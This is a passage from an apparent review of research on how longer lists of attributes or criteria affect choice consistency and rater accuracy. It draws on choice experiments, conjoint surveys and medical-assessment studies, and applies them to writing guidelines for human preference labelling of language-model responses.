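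In *Lost in the crowd?*, Spinks and Mortimer (2016) recorded the eye movements of 32 people as they chose between a conventional medicine, a complementary one and neither. Each person made eight choices, four about joint pain and four about insomnia. Each choice involved three to eight attributes, such as price, side effects and who recommended the product. Half the participants started with the shortest tasks and half with the longest. The researchers counted an attribute as ignored only if the person never looked at it for either medicine.

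| Number of attributes | Looked at every attribute, joint pain | Looked at every attribute, insomnia |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 88% |
| 4 | 100% | 78% |
| 5 | 63% | – |
| 6 | – | 56% |
| 8 | 53% | 50% |

Some of this fall is expected, because people have more chances to miss something on a longer list. If they had overlooked each attribute independently and at the same rate as in the three-attribute tasks, about 85% would have looked at all eight. Just over half did, so people also became more likely to miss any given attribute.

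Even so, participants ignored few of the added attributes. Spinks and Mortimer estimated the number of ignored attributes as 0.578n − 0.036n² plus terms for other factors, where n is the number of attributes shown. Going from three attributes to eight therefore adds about 0.9 ignored attributes. Participants looked at roughly four more attributes in the longest tasks than in the shortest, even though only half of them looked at everything. The share of raters who consider the whole list may therefore be too pessimistic a measure for developers.

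The negative squared term means non-attendance rose at a diminishing rate. Going from three attributes to four adds about 0.33 ignored attributes, while going from seven to eight adds only about 0.04. The evidence for this flattening is weaker than for the rise, since the squared term was significant only at the 10% level. The curve also turns downward just past eight attributes, where the data end, so it can't be used to predict what happens with ten or twelve attributes.

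In the regression, the number of attributes predicted non-attendance better than time pressure, task order or personal characteristics did. But the sample was small and came from the staff and PhD students of one Australian university. These participants were unusually well educated, so Spinks and Mortimer suspect that the general population would ignore more attributes.

A more serious weakness is that the tasks with five or more attributes also showed mock product labels, which greatly increased the amount of information on the screen. Non-attendance jumped when the labels appeared. In the joint pain tasks, all 32 people looked at everything with four attributes, 20 did with five, and 17 did with eight, so 12 of the total drop of 15 came when the labels were introduced. Among tasks with labels, and among those without, the number of people who looked at everything changed by at most three.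 The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the number of attributes alone, although it is good evidence that people overlook things on crowded screens.

The measure is also lenient, since one glance at one medicine's price counts as attending to price, even though comparing prices requires looking at both. With eight attributes, only 38% to 47% of participants looked at every attribute of any one medicine. Raters face a similar problem if they check the facts in the first response and only skim the second.

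### Whether ignoring an attribute is a mistake

*Discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention* (2023) models people as deciding how much information is worth the effort of processing. In this model, people ignore some attributes (non-attendance) because doing so makes the best use of their limited attention. For example, someone who will never take herbal medicine has no need to read its price. Non-attendance also depends on the options on offer, so a person might ignore price when all the prices are close and study it when they are far apart.

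Some of Spinks and Mortimer's findings fit this view badly. Most participants said that every attribute was potentially relevant, yet on average about 16% never looked at the price when it was shown, and up to 31% missed the warnings on the labels. Of the 32 participants, 22 looked at a larger share of the attributes in some tasks than in others, so most people weren't simply ignoring a fixed set of attributes they didn't care about.

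These results don't rule out the possibility that people ignore attributes sensibly, because people who ration their attention would also ignore different things in different tasks. A better test would be to make an ignored attribute more important, for example by widening the range of prices, and see whether people start to look at it. If they don't, they are probably missing things they care about.

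Earlier work by Mylène Lagarde, which Spinks and Mortimer discuss, suggests that the harm from ignored attributes depends on how researchers use the results. Accounting for them changed her estimates of what people would pay, but not how well the model predicted their choices. In preference labelling, ignored criteria can matter even when the reward model predicts new labels well, because developers use reward models to change how a language model writes. If raters ignored accuracy and the reward model gives it no weight, training can produce responses with far more errors than any the raters saw.

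Unlike patients, raters are also supposed to apply the developer's guideline rather than their own preferences. A patient who doesn't care about price can rightly ignore it, but a rater should still weigh a criterion they don't care about.

Raters can sometimes skip criteria without affecting the label. If response A already leads by four points and the remaining criteria could give B at most three, a careful rater can stop. But a rater who earns a fixed sum per label has a reason to stop sooner, when the remaining criteria could still reverse the result. A developer can't tell from the label alone whether the rater stopped too soon.

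### How many attributes health researchers use

Health researchers usually keep the number of attributes small. *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies* (Bauermeister, Golub and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found a median of five attributes. It gives the range as four to seven, although its table includes one study with nine and another with ten or eleven. *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that they typically used four to seven attributes, though three used eight, nine and ten. In both reviews, participants typically made about 12 choices.

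This is a convention that mostly reflects how many attributes researchers believe people can manage. It isn't evidence that eight would have been too many, because few of the studies tried eight and the reviews didn't compare consistency between short and long lists. Conjoint surveys, a closely related method, have shown people dozens of attributes.

Researchers often start with a much longer list of attributes and shorten it before the experiment. Fischer, Sadler and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment*, found 24 candidate attributes in the medical literature. They put each on a card and asked patients to sort the cards into important and unimportant, then rank the important ones. They combined these rankings with interviews and the national treatment guideline, and ended up with eight attributes.

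They then used a partial-profile design, which means that each task varies only some of the attributes. Every task compared three treatments on five attributes. Two of these, how the patient takes the drug and on what schedule, appeared every time. The other three came from a rotating set of six:

- risk of heart attack
- risk of stroke
- risk of nerve damage
- risk of nausea
- risk of severe low blood sugar
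- change in weight

A grey box above the treatments listed the three attributes left out of that task, and patients were told to assume these were the same for every treatment. Over 12 tasks, a patient would see each rotating attribute about six times. The analysis covered 583 patients and estimated weights for all eight attributes, even though no patient had to compare more than five at once.

Each rotating attribute varies in only half the tasks, so a study needs more choices to estimate its weight as precisely as if it varied in all of them. The analyst also has to assume that an attribute counts the same regardless of which other attributes are shown. If patients care more about stroke when the heart attack risk is also high, the analyst can't detect this from tasks that show only one of the two. Fischer and colleagues chose this design to reduce the burden on patients, but they had no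 comparison group that saw all eight attributes, so their study doesn't show how much it helped.

The grey box separates the number of attributes in the study from the number on which the options differ. These numbers are nearly the same in most choice experiments, because researchers usually choose designs in which the options share few or no levels, as Johnson, Ozdemir and Phillips (2010) note in *Effects of simplifying choice tasks on estimates of taste heterogeneity*. Pairs of model responses vary much more in how many criteria they differ on. Two answers to a simple factual question may differ only in length, while two essays may differ on every criterion in the guideline. Findings from choice experiments with eight attributes therefore apply best to pairs that differ on about eight criteria. Such pairs may be a small part of a labelling project, even if its guideline lists ten criteria.

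A developer can't copy the diabetes design directly, because the researchers invented their treatments and could give them all the same stroke risk. Model responses come as whole texts, so a rater told to ignore tone still reads it. The developer could select or edit pairs of responses to differ on only a few criteria, but editing takes work, and selection may leave out the pairs in which the criteria conflict most.

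## Conjoint surveys with up to 39 attributes

Political scientists have tested much longer lists of attributes than the choice experiments did. They use conjoint surveys, in which people choose between two invented profiles, such as candidates for office, shown side by side in a table with one attribute per row. A conjoint survey is nearly the same as a discrete choice experiment, but political scientists usually assign attribute values at random and report simple averages, without estimating how consistently people choose.

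Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the breaking point?*, asked how many attributes a conjoint table can hold before people stop answering thoughtfully. They found no breaking point, even with 39 attributes, the most they tested. This is the most direct test of whether a breaking point exists, and at first sight the result contradicts the worry about long labelling guidelines.

Their main measure is the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one of its attributes switches from one value to another, averaged over all respondents and over the random values of everything else in both profiles. In their hotel survey, for example, an ocean view had an effect of 0.175 relative to a mountain view when the table listed few attributes. People chose rooms with an ocean view 17.5 percentage points more often, about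 59% of the time against 41%.

If people ignore the table and pick at random in a share p of their choices, each effect shrinks to (1 − p) times its original size, according to the online appendix.

### Masking and filler attributes

Adding an attribute can change what the existing ones tell people, so a smaller effect doesn't by itself show that people are reading less carefully. Suppose voters care about same-sex marriage, and the table gives each candidate's party but not their position on the issue. Voters can guess the position from the party, so the effect of party includes part of the effect of the position. When the table states the position, the effect of party shrinks, even if everyone reads just as carefully as before.

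Bansak and colleagues call this masking. In the simplest case, with an attribute A in the table and an attribute B left out:

apparent effect of A = A's own effect + (effect of B × how strongly people think B goes with A)

The apparent effect correctly measures how A influences people who can't see B, and is wrong only as a measure of A's own effect. A short table therefore risks masking, while a long one risks satisficing, where respondents save effort, as Krosnick expected them to do on harder questions.

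To measure satisficing on its own, the researchers needed extra attributes that people don't connect with the original ones. They picked four core attributes, then ran a preliminary survey in which people saw only those attributes of a profile and guessed the values of others. An attribute qualified as a filler if no core attribute shifted the guesses about it by more than seven percentage points on average. The researchers had planned a threshold of five points but raised it after seeing the guesses, before the main experiment began.

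In the main experiment, people were randomly assigned tables with different numbers of filler attributes. The four core attributes always appeared, mixed in among the fillers, and each person made 15 choices. Since the fillers carry no information about the core attributes, adding them shouldn't change the core attributes' effects through masking.

### Senate candidates with irrelevant fillers

The first study was about US Senate candidates. The core attributes were party, age, and positions on same-sex marriage and health care. The researchers tested 16 possible fillers on 2,489 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Five qualified: marital status, elementary school, favourite highway, favourite vacation spot and a famous relative.

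They had planned to stop at five fillers. When five made little difference, they ran further surveys with up to 35, adding items such as the name of the family dog and the candidate's favourite dinosaur as a child. They didn't put these through the preliminary survey, but voters seem unlikely to infer anything about health care from a dog's name. They also repeated the experiment with 2,786 people from Survey Sampling International (SSI), who take fewer surveys than Mechanical Turk workers do.

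| Effect of sharing the candidate's … | No fillers | 35 fillers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| party, Mechanical Turk | 0.198 | 0.178 | 90% |
| position on same-sex marriage, Mechanical Turk | 0.228 | 0.206 | 90% |
| position on health care, Mechanical Turk | 0.193 | 0.151 | 78% |
| party, SSI | 0.197 | 0.176 | 89% |
| position on same-sex marriage, SSI | 0.190 | 0.122 | 64% |
| position on health care, SSI | 0.146 | 0.100 | 68% |

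The effects didn't fall steadily as fillers were added. The lowest party effect on Mechanical Turk, 0.147, came with six fillers, and in the SSI sample the effect of same-sex marriage had already dropped to 0.129 with a single filler. One extra line about a favourite highway could hardly cause a drop that large, so some of the differences between versions must be sampling error.

A voter has no reason to choose a senator by their dog's name, so an attentive person should choose the same way with or without the fillers. The declines in this study therefore measure lost attention fairly cleanly, and they are modest for a table nearly ten times as long. They were larger in the SSI sample, which fits Krosnick's view that the effect of a hard task depends on who is doing it.

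This is good evidence that people can pick out four important lines from 39. A voter should ignore the other 35, which are trivia, and can do so with little effort after seeing what they are. A rater with a long guideline has a different job, because the guideline's writers included each criterion believing that it matters.

### Hotel rooms with meaningful fillers

The second study is closer to the rater's problem because its fillers could reasonably affect the choice. People chose between hotel rooms that differed in view, floor, bedroom furniture and internet access. The researchers tested 38 possible fillers on 3,291 people and kept 18, including free services, pillow material and how often staff changed the towels. In a later survey of 3,307 people, they compared tables with 0 to 18 of these fillers, or 4 to 22 attributes in total.

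| Measure | No fillers | 6 fillers | 18 fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an ocean view | 0.175 | 0.141 | 0.082 |
| Effect of a king bed and small couch | 0.098 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Effect of paid fast internet instead of free standard internet | −0.303 | −0.194 | −0.131 |
| Variation in choices explained by the core attributes | 13.3% | 6.4% | 2.6% |

The floor had almost no effect with any number of fillers. The other three effects shrank by more than half as fillers were added, but remained clearly different from 0 and kept roughly the same proportions. The internet effect was 1.7 times the size of the view effect with no fillers, 1.4 times with six and 1.6 times with 18.

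Bansak and colleagues emphasise this stability. They say that political scientists rarely use more than ten attributes, and that each effect kept at least two-thirds of its size with six filler attributes. The figures in their appendix put the internet effect slightly lower, at 64%. They conclude that satisficing does not seriously limit the number of attributes within the range they tested, and advise researchers to choose attributes with masking and realism in mind.

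The same numbers could also mean that people often chose at random. With 18 fillers, the view effect kept 47% of its size, the internet effect 43% and the bed effect 38%. If the decline were all due to people ignoring the table, the appendix's formula implies that they ignored it in more than half of their choices. A survey can still show which attributes matter most under those conditions, but more than half of a developer's preference labels would be random.

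Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues ran a companion experiment on the same two platforms, reported in *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* (2018). They had people make up to 30 choices and found only limited increases in satisficing. This suggests that researchers can give each person dozens of choices in similar surveys without much loss of quality.

### How effects can shrink when people stay attentive

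Part of the decline in the hotel study may reflect real preferences rather than carelessness. When a table lists 18 more features that people care about, they base some of their choices on those features and fewer on the view.

A probit model, which uses the normal distribution where Bradley–Terry uses the logistic, makes this easy to see:

P(person chooses A) = Φ(d / σ)

The probability that the person chooses A is Φ(d/σ), where d is A's advantage on the attribute being studied, σ² is the variance of everything else that affects the choice, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If d is 0.5 and the remaining variance is 1, the person chooses A 69% of the time. If meaningful fillers raise the variance to 4, that drops to 60%. This can happen even if the person reads every line and values the view as much as before, because the room with the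 view loses more often when the other room has a free hot breakfast.

This probably can't explain the whole decline. In a probit model, the view effect would fall from 0.175 to 0.082 only if the remaining variance rose to about 4.6 times its original level, so the 18 fillers would have to add an average of about 20% of that original variance each. By the same calculation, the view contributed only about 10%. The average filler would have to matter more than an ocean view, even though the fillers included hallway decor and the type of chocolate on the pillow. Differences in taste make this a little less implausible, because if half the guests love feather pillows and half hate them, pillows can decide many choices while having no effect on average.

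The survey also asked people to rate each room separately, and the core effects declined in much the same way. Bansak and colleagues infer that the decline is unlikely to come from choice rates reaching a ceiling or floor. The ratings are also evidence against the variance explanation, because an attentive person who adds up a room's features should give the same number of extra points for a view, whatever else is in the table. But a rating scale has fixed ends, so people may give each feature a smaller part of the scale when there are more features.

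The appendix doesn't separate the two explanations. Its formal model adds the attributes' effects directly to the outcome, so a new filler leaves the core effects unchanged unless people satisfice. Adding effects this way is reasonable for ratings but not for choices, because a probability can't go above 1 however many good features a room has. The appendix also tests for hidden forms of masking, such as a filler that only Republicans or only older people connect with a core attribute, and finds little sign of them.

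The hotel data could support a sharper test, because the researchers also randomized the fillers. If people read the long table attentively, the core attributes and fillers together should predict their choices at least as well as the core attributes alone did in the short table. Differences in taste, such as some guests' dislike of feather pillows, would complicate the analysis. Until someone separates the two explanations, the hotel results put an upper bound on satisficing, and the true amount may be well below it.

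### What a short guideline can mask

Masking is the best argument against cutting a guideline to two or three criteria. If the guideline leaves out something raters care about, they may use the remaining criteria as proxies for it.

Suppose a guideline asks raters about clarity but not accuracy, so they don't check facts. They give clarity a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 3, and they believe that a response one point clearer is, on average, half a point more accurate. Clarity then gets a weight of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 in their labels.

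A survey researcher can handle the inflated weight by describing the result carefully. A developer has a bigger problem, because the reward model learns that weight and training then acts on it. The language model may learn to write more clearly without getting more facts right, and raters could then no longer infer accuracy from clarity. The reward would still rise by 2.5 for each point of clarity, although raters would value that point at only 1 if they knew that accuracy had stayed the same.

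The comparison with conjoint surveys is imperfect. Respondents can't see a candidate's position on health care if the table omits it, but some raters will notice and count a response's factual errors even if the guideline doesn't mention accuracy. Masking is therefore most likely for qualities that take effort to check, such as whether code runs or a citation exists.

For the same reason, adding a criterion to a guideline doesn't guarantee that masking stops. A conjoint table shows the value of each new attribute, so voters no longer need to guess it, but a rater who sees "accuracy" on a list still has to check the facts. If the list is long and time is short, the rater may satisfice and go on judging accuracy by how clear and confident the response is. A long guideline may therefore lead to both satisficing and masking.

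This suggests that an important missing criterion is worth adding only if raters have the time and means to check it. Otherwise, adding it may change the wording of the guideline without changing the labels.

### Eye movements in longer tables

In July 2019, 122 people at a Duke University laboratory chose between invented candidates for president while researchers recorded their eye movements. Each person made 120 choices, in six blocks of 20 shown in random order. Each block used a different combination of five, eight or eleven attributes and two or three candidates.

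People looked at about 71% of the ten cells in the smallest table and 45% of the 33 cells in the largest, so the number they looked at rose from about seven to 15. This agrees with Spinks and Mortimer's finding for medicines that people miss more of a longer list but also take in more overall. Part of the drop in coverage came from adding a third candidate, which lowered coverage by about ten percentage points when the number of attributes stayed the same.

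The order in which people read the table didn't change systematically with the number of attributes, but adding a third candidate made them more likely to read down one candidate's column before moving to the next. Payne had found the same difference between adding attributes and adding options more than 40 years earlier, using envelopes on a board. This agreement strengthens the case that raters comparing two responses will keep their usual method as criteria are added and skip more.

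Although people didn't read everything in the tables, the largest effects hardly changed as the tables grew. Strong support for gun control, compared with strong opposition, raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 52 percentage points in the smallest table and 46 in the largest. People looked most at the policy positions, which also influenced their choices most. The researchers concluded that people adapt to a longer table by concentrating on what matters to them. But the link was weak for individuals. When attributes were ranked by how much a person looked at them and by how much they influenced that person's choices, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.32.

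The effect of party fell further, from 16 points to 10. Inattention or masking could explain this. Every table gave the candidates' parties, but the small tables left out most of the policy positions, so people had more reason to infer those positions from party. Bansak and colleagues took care to find fillers that would avoid this problem. The comparison also mixes the effects of the extra attributes with those of the third candidate.

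The results apply best to people who are free to decide what matters. Most participants were liberal, and candidates' positions on gun control, taxes on the wealthy and same-sex marriage had by far the largest effects on their choices. Such a voter loses little by ignoring a candidate's religion, but a rater has to consider every criterion the developer asks for, even if it matters little to them.

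### How often people repeat a choice

Neither experiment shows how reliable a single choice is. To find out, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint surveys with 3,289 new respondents (*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, 2026). Each person made five choices and then saw the first pair again with the two profiles' positions swapped.

When a question was repeated moments later, people picked the same profile only 77% of the time on average, with a range of 73% to 81% across the eight surveys. Memory can't have helped much, since none of the 9,472 people in the full set of surveys reported noticing a repeated question. Yet the average effects closely matched the originals, with a median within-survey correlation of 0.9.

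A repeat rate of 77% implies, by the formula for agreement between two raters, that about 87% of choices match the person's own preference and 13% go against it. If these errors are unrelated to the preference, they multiply every average effect by 1 − 2 × 0.13, or about 0.74. A true effect of 0.20 would then be measured as about 0.15, which is still easy to detect in a large survey.

Clayton and colleagues also asked people ordinary survey questions about the same subjects. When people answered both kinds of question again about a week later, they repeated 79.5% of their conjoint choices and 87% to 97% of their answers about party and policy. Some of this gap may come from having to combine several attributes into one choice, which would favour asking raters about one criterion at a time. But people have usually had years to decide which party they support, and few raters have a settled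 view of which answer explains photosynthesis better, so their single-criterion ratings may be less consistent than these survey answers.

Clayton and colleagues largely agree with Bansak and colleagues about the number of attributes. Clayton's team expected people to repeat their choices less often when tables were more complex, including when they had more attributes, but found no systematic effect. Only highly artificial designs changed reliability, and not by enough to matter in practice.

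The tests might have missed a moderate effect of the number of attributes, because they also showed no systematic effect of how different the two profiles were. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will repeat a choice more often when one option is much better, and the raters who judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries showed signs of this.

### Stable averages from noisy choices

The conjoint results are easier to reconcile with the choice experiments than they first appear, because the two groups of researchers measure different things. Bansak and colleagues test whether the average effects remain visible and in proportion. The travel researchers who let error variance change from task to task measure how much randomness there is in each choice. Adding attributes can make individual choices much more random while leaving the average effects nearly intact.

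The hotel survey may be an example. Its effects stayed in roughly the same proportions to one another, just as the Chilean travellers' trade-offs between time and money showed no systematic change. But if all of the decline were random error, the error variance would have risen about fivefold between the shortest table and the longest, which a choice modeller would report as a severe loss of consistency.

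The average effects are still detectable because they come from so many choices. People made about 4,500 choices with the longest hotel table, enough to put the view effect of 0.082 nearly six standard errors from 0. But they chose rooms with an ocean view only about 54% of the time, so the view was little help in predicting any one choice.

Suppose the raters on a project read both responses properly for half of their labels and toss a coin for the rest. Take a pair in which an attentive rater would choose the better response 90% of the time:

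| Labels on the pair | Wrong if raters are attentive | Wrong if half the labels are coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 30% |
| Majority of three | 3% | 22% |

Across thousands of such pairs, the average effect of each criterion would halve but the criteria would keep their order of importance, so this project would look robust by the standards of a conjoint survey. But the damage is severe for individual pairs, which often have only one label or a handful in preference datasets.

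How much the damage matters depends on how the developer uses the labels. A reward model learns from all the pairs together, so it benefits from averaging much as a conjoint survey does. If the effects halve, the model needs roughly four times as many labels to estimate them with the same relative precision. The extra labels are expensive, but the model can still learn the broad weights on common criteria.

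Averaging helps much less when a few labels carry most of the information. If the right choice depends on a dangerous medical error in only 50 of a dataset's pairs, the reward model has to learn how much such errors matter from those 50 labels, and thousands of pairs about tone won't make up for mistakes in them. A developer who uses single labels to test a finished reward model has a similar problem. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model would match only 70% of them, and a model that matched more would be agreeing with some of the raters' mistakes.

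## Raters who score two dimensions against raters who score six or seven

People in choice experiments and conjoint surveys can read every attribute off a table, but a rater comparing two model responses has to find the evidence for each criterion in ordinary text. Examiners in medical training have a similar task when they watch a trainee treat a patient, often in a simulation, and score the performance on several dimensions, such as communication and decision making. A mistake can come at any moment, and the examiner has to notice it, decide which dimension it belongs to and judge how serious it is.

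Examiners score one performance at a time on each dimension, while preference raters usually make a single choice between two responses. In the main experiments, examiners also saw each video only once and couldn't pause it, whereas a preference rater can reread a response. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how much a careful rater of text would miss. They better match raters who read quickly and only once, like those de Langis and colleagues found skipping the later parts of responses.

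### Two dimensions against seven

Tavares (2014), in *The Impact of Mental Workload on Rater Performance and Behaviour*, reports an experiment with 44 senior students from Canadian paramedic programmes. Each student watched three nine-minute videos of a paramedic treating a patient who goes into cardiac arrest. Half the students scored seven dimensions: situation awareness, history gathering, patient assessment, decision making, resource utilization, communication and procedural skill. The other half scored only history gathering and procedural skill. While watching, the students named aloud every behaviour relevant to their dimensions. Tavares then compared the groups on the two dimensions they shared, to isolate the effect of scoring the other five.

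Tavares, Ginsburg and Eva (2016), in *Selecting and Simplifying*, ran a similar experiment with 85 experienced examiners.

| Measure, on the two shared dimensions | Students, 7 | Students, 2 | Examiners, 7 | Examiners, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-gathering behaviours identified | 16.1% | 33.2% | 24.0% | 38.6% |
| Procedural-skill behaviours identified | 10.5% | 21.8% | 23.5% | 36.2% |
| Reliability of one rater | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
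| Reliability of the average of ten raters | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

All raters missed most of the relevant behaviours, but those scoring seven dimensions missed more than those scoring two. Students scoring two dimensions also gave the three performances clearly different average scores, while students scoring seven could not reliably tell the best performance from the middling one.

The two experiments' percentages are not comparable because the researchers built the lists of relevant behaviours differently. For the students, a behaviour counted if at least two of them had named it. For the examiners, two experienced raters compiled most of the list by pausing and rewinding the videos.

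A single examiner's scores were nearly useless with either form, but the longer form would need many more examiners to reach the same reliability. By the standard formula for averaging independent raters, about 18 examiners scoring seven dimensions would match the reliability of ten scoring two. This estimate is rough because reliability depends on how much the performances really differ, and each experiment used only three. For the same reason, the gap between students and examiners is weak evidence about the effect of experience.

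The count of behaviours may also understate what raters with seven dimensions noticed. Raters named behaviours while the video was running, and those with seven dimensions had more to name, so they may have seen some behaviours that they had no time to mention. Tavares did rule out the simpler explanation that raters noticed the behaviours but filed them under other dimensions, because the gap remained when he gave raters credit for these.

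Employers have a similar problem in assessment centres, where they watch job candidates do exercises and rate them on several dimensions. Gaugler and Thornton (1989), in *Number of Assessment Center Dimensions as a Determinant of Assessor Accuracy*, trained 131 undergraduates to rate 3, 6 or 9 dimensions. The number of dimensions significantly affected some of the students' judgements but not others, so a longer form may not lower every measure of quality.

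### How raters cut the work down

Research assistants interviewed the examiners after the last video, and Tavares analysed the 43 interviews with those who had scored seven dimensions. Many had simplified the task. Some focused on the few dimensions they thought most important. One said they had chosen situation awareness, procedural skill, resource utilization and communication, and had used decision making least. Others looked for whatever was easiest to spot or paid attention only to mistakes. One said that when overwhelmed they would "look for things that were obvious, instead of trying to dig, dig, dig".

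Some raters wrote themselves notes or kept rereading the definitions. Tavares couldn't tell whether this helped or just gave them more to do.

Theories of satisficing predict these shortcuts, which could explain why reliability fell. If one examiner concentrates on communication and another on procedures, they are in effect scoring different performances. Averaging over many raters reduces this kind of error, but it helps less with the habit of looking for the obvious, since the same things are probably obvious to everyone. People's accounts of their own judgements are weak evidence, as Wu's swapped responses showed, but here they fit what the raters did.

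Several raters also said that one action could fall under more than one dimension, or that sorting behaviours into categories was the hardest part. A preference rater has the same problem when a response omits a safety warning, because the omission could count against accuracy, completeness or safety. Longer lists of criteria are likely to have more of these overlaps.

The interviews also suggest that the effect may shrink with practice. One examiner first concentrated on three or four dimensions and added the others as the first ones became familiar. The experiment ended after three videos, whereas a preference rater may use the same guideline for months. These experiments were too short to show whether the difference between two and seven dimensions would last.

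The researchers also tried to overload the raters by telling half of them to score the paramedic and the actors who played the paramedic's colleagues. This extra task had no clear effect on the ratings, apparently because raters ignored the actors, as one rater described doing.

Extra work does more harm when raters can't ignore it. In another experiment in the thesis, 20 raters assessed paramedic candidates in a practical exam. Half only watched, while the other half also played a member of the patient's family. Those who only watched wrote 15.6 comments per candidate and those who also acted wrote 12.2, although both groups gave similar scores. A preference rater who has to converse with a model while judging its replies is in much the same position as the raters who acted.

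### Three raters with two dimensions each

If a long form spreads raters' attention too thinly, the dimensions can be divided among several people. *Asking for Less and Getting More* (Tavares, Sadowski and Eva, 2018) tested this with 87 paramedic educators. One group scored four videos on six dimensions. The others scored the same videos on only two of the six, and the researchers then randomly combined these raters in threes to produce complete sets of scores. After each video, every rater also said what feedback they would give the paramedic.

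| Measure | One rater, six dimensions | Three raters, two dimensions each |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between raters or sets of raters | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Feedback statements per video | 27.7 | 42.9 |
| Left out a dimension on at least one video | 69.5% | 23.8% |
| Gave only one statement on some dimension | 91.0% | 42.9% |

Reliability was clearly higher when the work was divided, but part of the gain may come from having more raters, because each combined set contains three people's judgements.

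The pooling could even account for all of the gain. By the standard formula, averaging the scores of three people who each rated all six dimensions would raise agreement from 0.58 to about 0.81. That is slightly higher than the 0.79 for the divided form, with the same number of people watching the same videos. The experiment had no such group, so the 0.81 is a prediction, and it assumes that the raters' errors are independent. But a developer with three raters per item can't conclude from this experiment that giving each rater a third of the criteria produces more reliable scores than giving all of them the whole list.

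The confidence interval for the divided form, 0.73 to 0.76, is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers got it by reshuffling the same raters 15 times. It measures how much the result depends on which raters were grouped together. Different raters or videos could change the result by much more.

The feedback is better evidence because it allows a comparison between individuals. Raters with six dimensions gave 4.2 to 5.1 statements per dimension, depending on the video, and raters with two gave 6.0 to 9.2. Those with two gave more in all 12 comparisons (four videos and three pairs of dimensions), and nine of the differences were statistically significant. Pooling and the problem of talking over the video can't explain this, since raters gave this feedback individually and after the video ended. However, those with six dimensions may have tired of talking or forgotten more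 by the end.

In total, though, a rater scoring six dimensions made about 28 statements, compared with 14 for a rater scoring two, which matches the pattern Spinks and Mortimer found in eye movements. If a developer can afford only one rater per item, the long form still collects more information overall, though less on each criterion.

The share of raters who left out at least one dimension also makes the loss seem larger than it was. With six dimensions and four videos, a rater had 24 chances to omit one. If omissions were independent, 69.5% would correspond to skipping a dimension about 5% of the time, and 23.8% to about 1%. Omissions probably cluster in certain raters, but most raters with six dimensions still covered most of them. Raters may also have considered the dimensions they left out of their feedback, since they had to score them anyway.

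About 3% of statements in both groups were false, so raters with fewer dimensions said more with about the same accuracy. The average scores for the four videos were nearly the same: 5.4, 2.9, 4.3 and 2.5 with six dimensions, and 5.2, 2.8, 4.1 and 2.7 with the divided form. The longer form made individual scores less dependable but didn't make raters harsher or more lenient overall. This kind of error does less harm to a reward model trained on many labels than a consistent shift in scores would.

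### Checklists with twice as many items

A form can get much longer without visible harm if its items are simple enough. In *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability*, Hurley, Giffin and colleagues (2015) studied a practical exam in which medical students examine actors playing patients. They sent 57 emergency physicians and senior trainees four ten-minute videos of a student, two with 20-item checklists and two with 40-item checklists. Each item could be marked only satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Four physicians had already agreed on the correct answers by watching the videos repeatedly, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement between raters.

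On the 20 core items that appeared in both versions, accuracy was 85.6% with the short list and 84.5% with the long one. The difference could easily be due to chance. The data make a loss of more than about three percentage points unlikely, which is evidence that doubling the list did little harm to accuracy. The evidence on agreement is weaker. Agreement on the core items fell in two of the four cases, rose in one and hardly changed in the other, and none of the differences was significant.

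The content of the case affected the physicians' accuracy far more than the length of the list. Adding 20 items lowered accuracy by about one point, but with 20 items, accuracy was 93% for knee pain and only 72% for vertigo.

The contrast with the paramedic experiments suggests that the kind of criterion matters more than the number. A rater scoring "asked where the pain is" looks for one event and can tick it off and forget it. A rater scoring "communication" has to collect evidence throughout the performance, decide what counts and weigh good moments against bad. By this reasoning, a labelling guideline could add "the code runs" or "the answer is under 200 words" with little harm to the rater's other judgements, while adding "helpful" or "well reasoned" would harm them more.

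*Optimizing assessors' mental workload in rater-based assessment* (Paravattil and Wilby, 2019) offers a related explanation. Physicians with the short checklist still had to judge the whole performance, because Hurley and colleagues had removed the less important items rather than whole areas of competence, but paramedic raters with two dimensions could ignore much of what happened. If this is right, developers gain little from deleting minor items and more from removing criteria that require a separate search through the response.

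Neither explanation has been tested directly, because the experiments differed in more than the kind of criterion. Hurley and colleagues compared a long list with a longer one. If the first few additions do most of the damage, as Spinks and Mortimer's flattening curve may indicate, even Hurley's shorter list may already have been past that point. The physicians also watched the videos unsupervised and could have replayed them, despite instructions not to. A better experiment would have raters score the same material with either five extra yes-or-no items or five extra dimensions, then compare the effects on the criteria both groups share.

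Hurley and colleagues also cite some evidence against longer checklists. In a 1992 study by Nu Viet Vu and others, the actors playing the patients did the rating, using lists of 5 to 30 items, and their accuracy fell as the lists grew. An actor presumably can't tick boxes during a consultation and has to remember what happened, so even simple items may become a burden when raters can't record each answer as they go.

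### Whether mental workload is the cause

Tavares expected longer forms to reduce quality because they would exceed the limits of working memory. The results fit that prediction, but direct measurements of workload mostly don't support the working-memory explanation.

Paravattil and Wilby reviewed six experiments on workload in medical assessment. In the four that measured workload, it did not fall after researchers trained the raters or cut the number of dimensions. Yet ratings improved in all three experiments that cut the number of dimensions.

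In the student experiment, participants rated how demanding the task felt on a standard questionnaire, and the average scores were almost the same, 50.8 with seven dimensions and 51.4 with two. They also wore a device on the arm that vibrated at random intervals, and they pressed a button to stop it. People with less attention to spare are thought to respond more slowly. Students scoring seven dimensions took 874 milliseconds on average to respond, and those scoring two took 732. This difference is in the expected direction, but with only 44 students it could easily be due to chance.

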